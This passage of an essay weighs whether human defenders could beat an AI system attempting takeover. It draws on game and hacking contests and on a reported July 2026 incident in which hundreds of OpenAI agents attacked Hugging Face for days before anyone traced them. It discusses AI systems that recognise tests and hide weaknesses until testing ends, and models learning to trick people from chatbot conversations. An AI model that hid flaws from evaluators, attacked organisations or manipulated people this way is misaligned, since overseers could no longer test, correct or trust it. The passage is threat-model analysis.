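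Some contests include opponents who respond. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held one in which seven automated systems attacked each other's software while repairing their own. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams in a similar contest at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of 15. The result is weak evidence about current systems, because it is a decade old and Mayhem wasn't a language model. Companies that sell security agents sometimes publish figures for break-ins at real organisations. These figures are evidence about responsive opponents only if the defenders were looking for an intruder and free to stop it, and sellers have little reason to make that clear.

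The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved a real organisation with real staff. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

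By then the attack had been over for a week, so OpenAI's response came too late to affect it. Hugging Face's staff may have done something during those three days that the agents had to work around, but we can't tell from the dates alone. Step 2 assumes that people respond to what they see, but here the people best placed to stop the agents didn't realise for a week that the agents were theirs.

### How many attempts would defenders get?

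The people who beat these systems could nearly always lose without serious consequences. In OpenAI Five's public trial, the first human win came after hundreds of defeats. Xiong had a losing score on his first day, and the reporters risked nothing if Claudius refused. Defenders who lost the first serious contest over a takeover might not get another. If their chances resembled those of a typical team in OpenAI's public trial, which won 0.6 per cent of the time, they would probably lose that contest, even if someone would have found a winning strategy after enough attempts.

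Defenders could take some of their losses in tests beforehand, though. A developer can run as many copies of its own system as it can afford, and can look inside the network, which Wang and colleagues chose not to do. But the comparison with Go fails because KataGo couldn't tell that anyone was studying it. A system that recognised a test could hide the weakness the testers were looking for, or behave well until the test was over.

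What defenders learn about one system may also help them against others. The ring trick worked on Go programs from several teams, and people could share it through a few game records. Defenders in a takeover would be worse off if the system kept learning during the contest, or if they faced a slightly different version each time, as AlphaStar's opponents did with its five versions.

An AI system planning a takeover would also have few attempts. KataGo had played an enormous number of games under exactly the rules it would face, and it still had a blind spot that an amateur would not have. The AI system would have had no such practice, so it would probably have more blind spots, although its opponents would have less time to find them.

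People may be easier to study than the AI. Chatbots already talk with hundreds of millions of them, and a developer that trained its models on the outcomes of those conversations would be giving the models something like the games that KataGo's adversary trained on, which it played against a frozen copy of KataGo. Unlike the frozen copy, people learn from being tricked and warn each other, but this protects them only against tricks that somebody has noticed.
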